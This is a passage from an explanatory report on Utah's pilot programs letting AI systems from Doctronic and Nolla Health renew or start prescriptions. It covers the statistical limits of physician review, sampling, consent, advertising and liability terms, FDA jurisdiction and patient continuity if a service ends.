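The true rate could be far lower than these limits, and nobody has good figures on how often clinicians make serious mistakes when they renew prescriptions from a queue. If they err this way 1 percent of the time, an AI with the same rate would be no worse. But 250 clean reviews can't show that a program is safer than a fairly careful doctor.

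The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit for 250 renewals doubles to about 2.4 percent. Reviewers who rely on the patient history the AI took could easily miss half the errors, because that history leaves out anything the AI failed to ask about.

It also assumes that the program stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious referrals. That would help many patients, but the program would no longer be quite the one that physicians checked. The same interview mentions plans to add drugs to the formulary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello calls this risk "scope creep", meaning that vendors may make large changes after adoption without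 the scrutiny they faced at the start. A cautious regulator would restart the count after any change that made approval more likely.

In the third phase, if the AI issued 1,000 renewals in a month and two contained serious errors, a random 10 percent sample would miss both about 81 percent of the time (0.9²). The state would then depend on pharmacists and patients to report the harm.

### Nolla Health and first prescriptions

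In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorized its AI to prescribe acne treatments, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Unlike Doctronic's, Nolla's AI diagnoses patients and starts them on new drugs. Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that prices start at $4.99 a month.

The AI may treat only mild to moderate acne in adults and may prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding or has severe acne. According to the FAQ, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases, and the AI must have excluded every patient it should have. Physicians then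 review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued, and later check at least 10 percent each month. A severe adverse event would return the system to full physician review.

This is stricter than Doctronic's first phase in one respect, because each case gets two reviewers, even though the drugs are less dangerous. A 3 percent error rate would be alarming for apixaban, but most mistakes with azelaic acid would lead to irritated skin or a few months of using the wrong cream.

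Informed consent requires more for a first prescription than for a renewal. A Doctronic patient has usually heard about the drug from an earlier doctor, but a Nolla patient may never have discussed acne treatment with anyone. Someone starting tretinoin needs to know that it can irritate the skin, that other treatments exist, and that they should stop using it and get advice if they become pregnant. The pregnancy warning is needed even with an exclusion at sign-up, because a patient may become pregnant later.

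*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's agreement with Nolla, shows that officials learned from Doctronic's terms of service. It forbids Nolla from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and has the office review the terms before launch. Its rules on advertising are looser. Nolla may advertise products to people using the AI if it labels the advertisements and discloses any sponsorship. A patient who has just learned that they have acne is easy to sell a face wash to, and could take an advertisement beside the diagnosis as part of the medical advice.

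### Whether the FDA will step in

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that neither state nor federal law technically lets AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene.

The federal question is partly whether the software is a medical device. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its advice. In the first phase, Doctronic could try to argue that its AI merely advises the physician who approves each renewal, although the AI also deals directly with patients. That argument becomes much harder once the AI sends renewals to pharmacies without a physician's approval. Utah says its agreements cover only state law and leave the FDA's authority intact.

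The FDA's decision not to act is not clearance, but a patient who hears that the agency "allows" AI prescribing might think federal reviewers have examined the evidence, as they would for a new drug. The state also says its own agreements are not endorsements. Under one long-term model in its slides, the FDA would evaluate how an AI was trained, and the state would supervise a "digital residency" like a young doctor's.

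### If the program ends

Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026. The office can grant up to two 12-month extensions, but it is unclear whether Doctronic received one. Under the original agreement, either the office or the company could end the program at any time and for any reason.

If the service stopped, patients taking most drugs on the formulary would have time to find another prescriber. Patients taking apixaban would have less time, because its protection against stroke fades within a day or two of the last dose. Before a patient comes to rely on the AI for renewals, Doctronic should tell them that the service may stop, and should help them arrange another way to get the drug.
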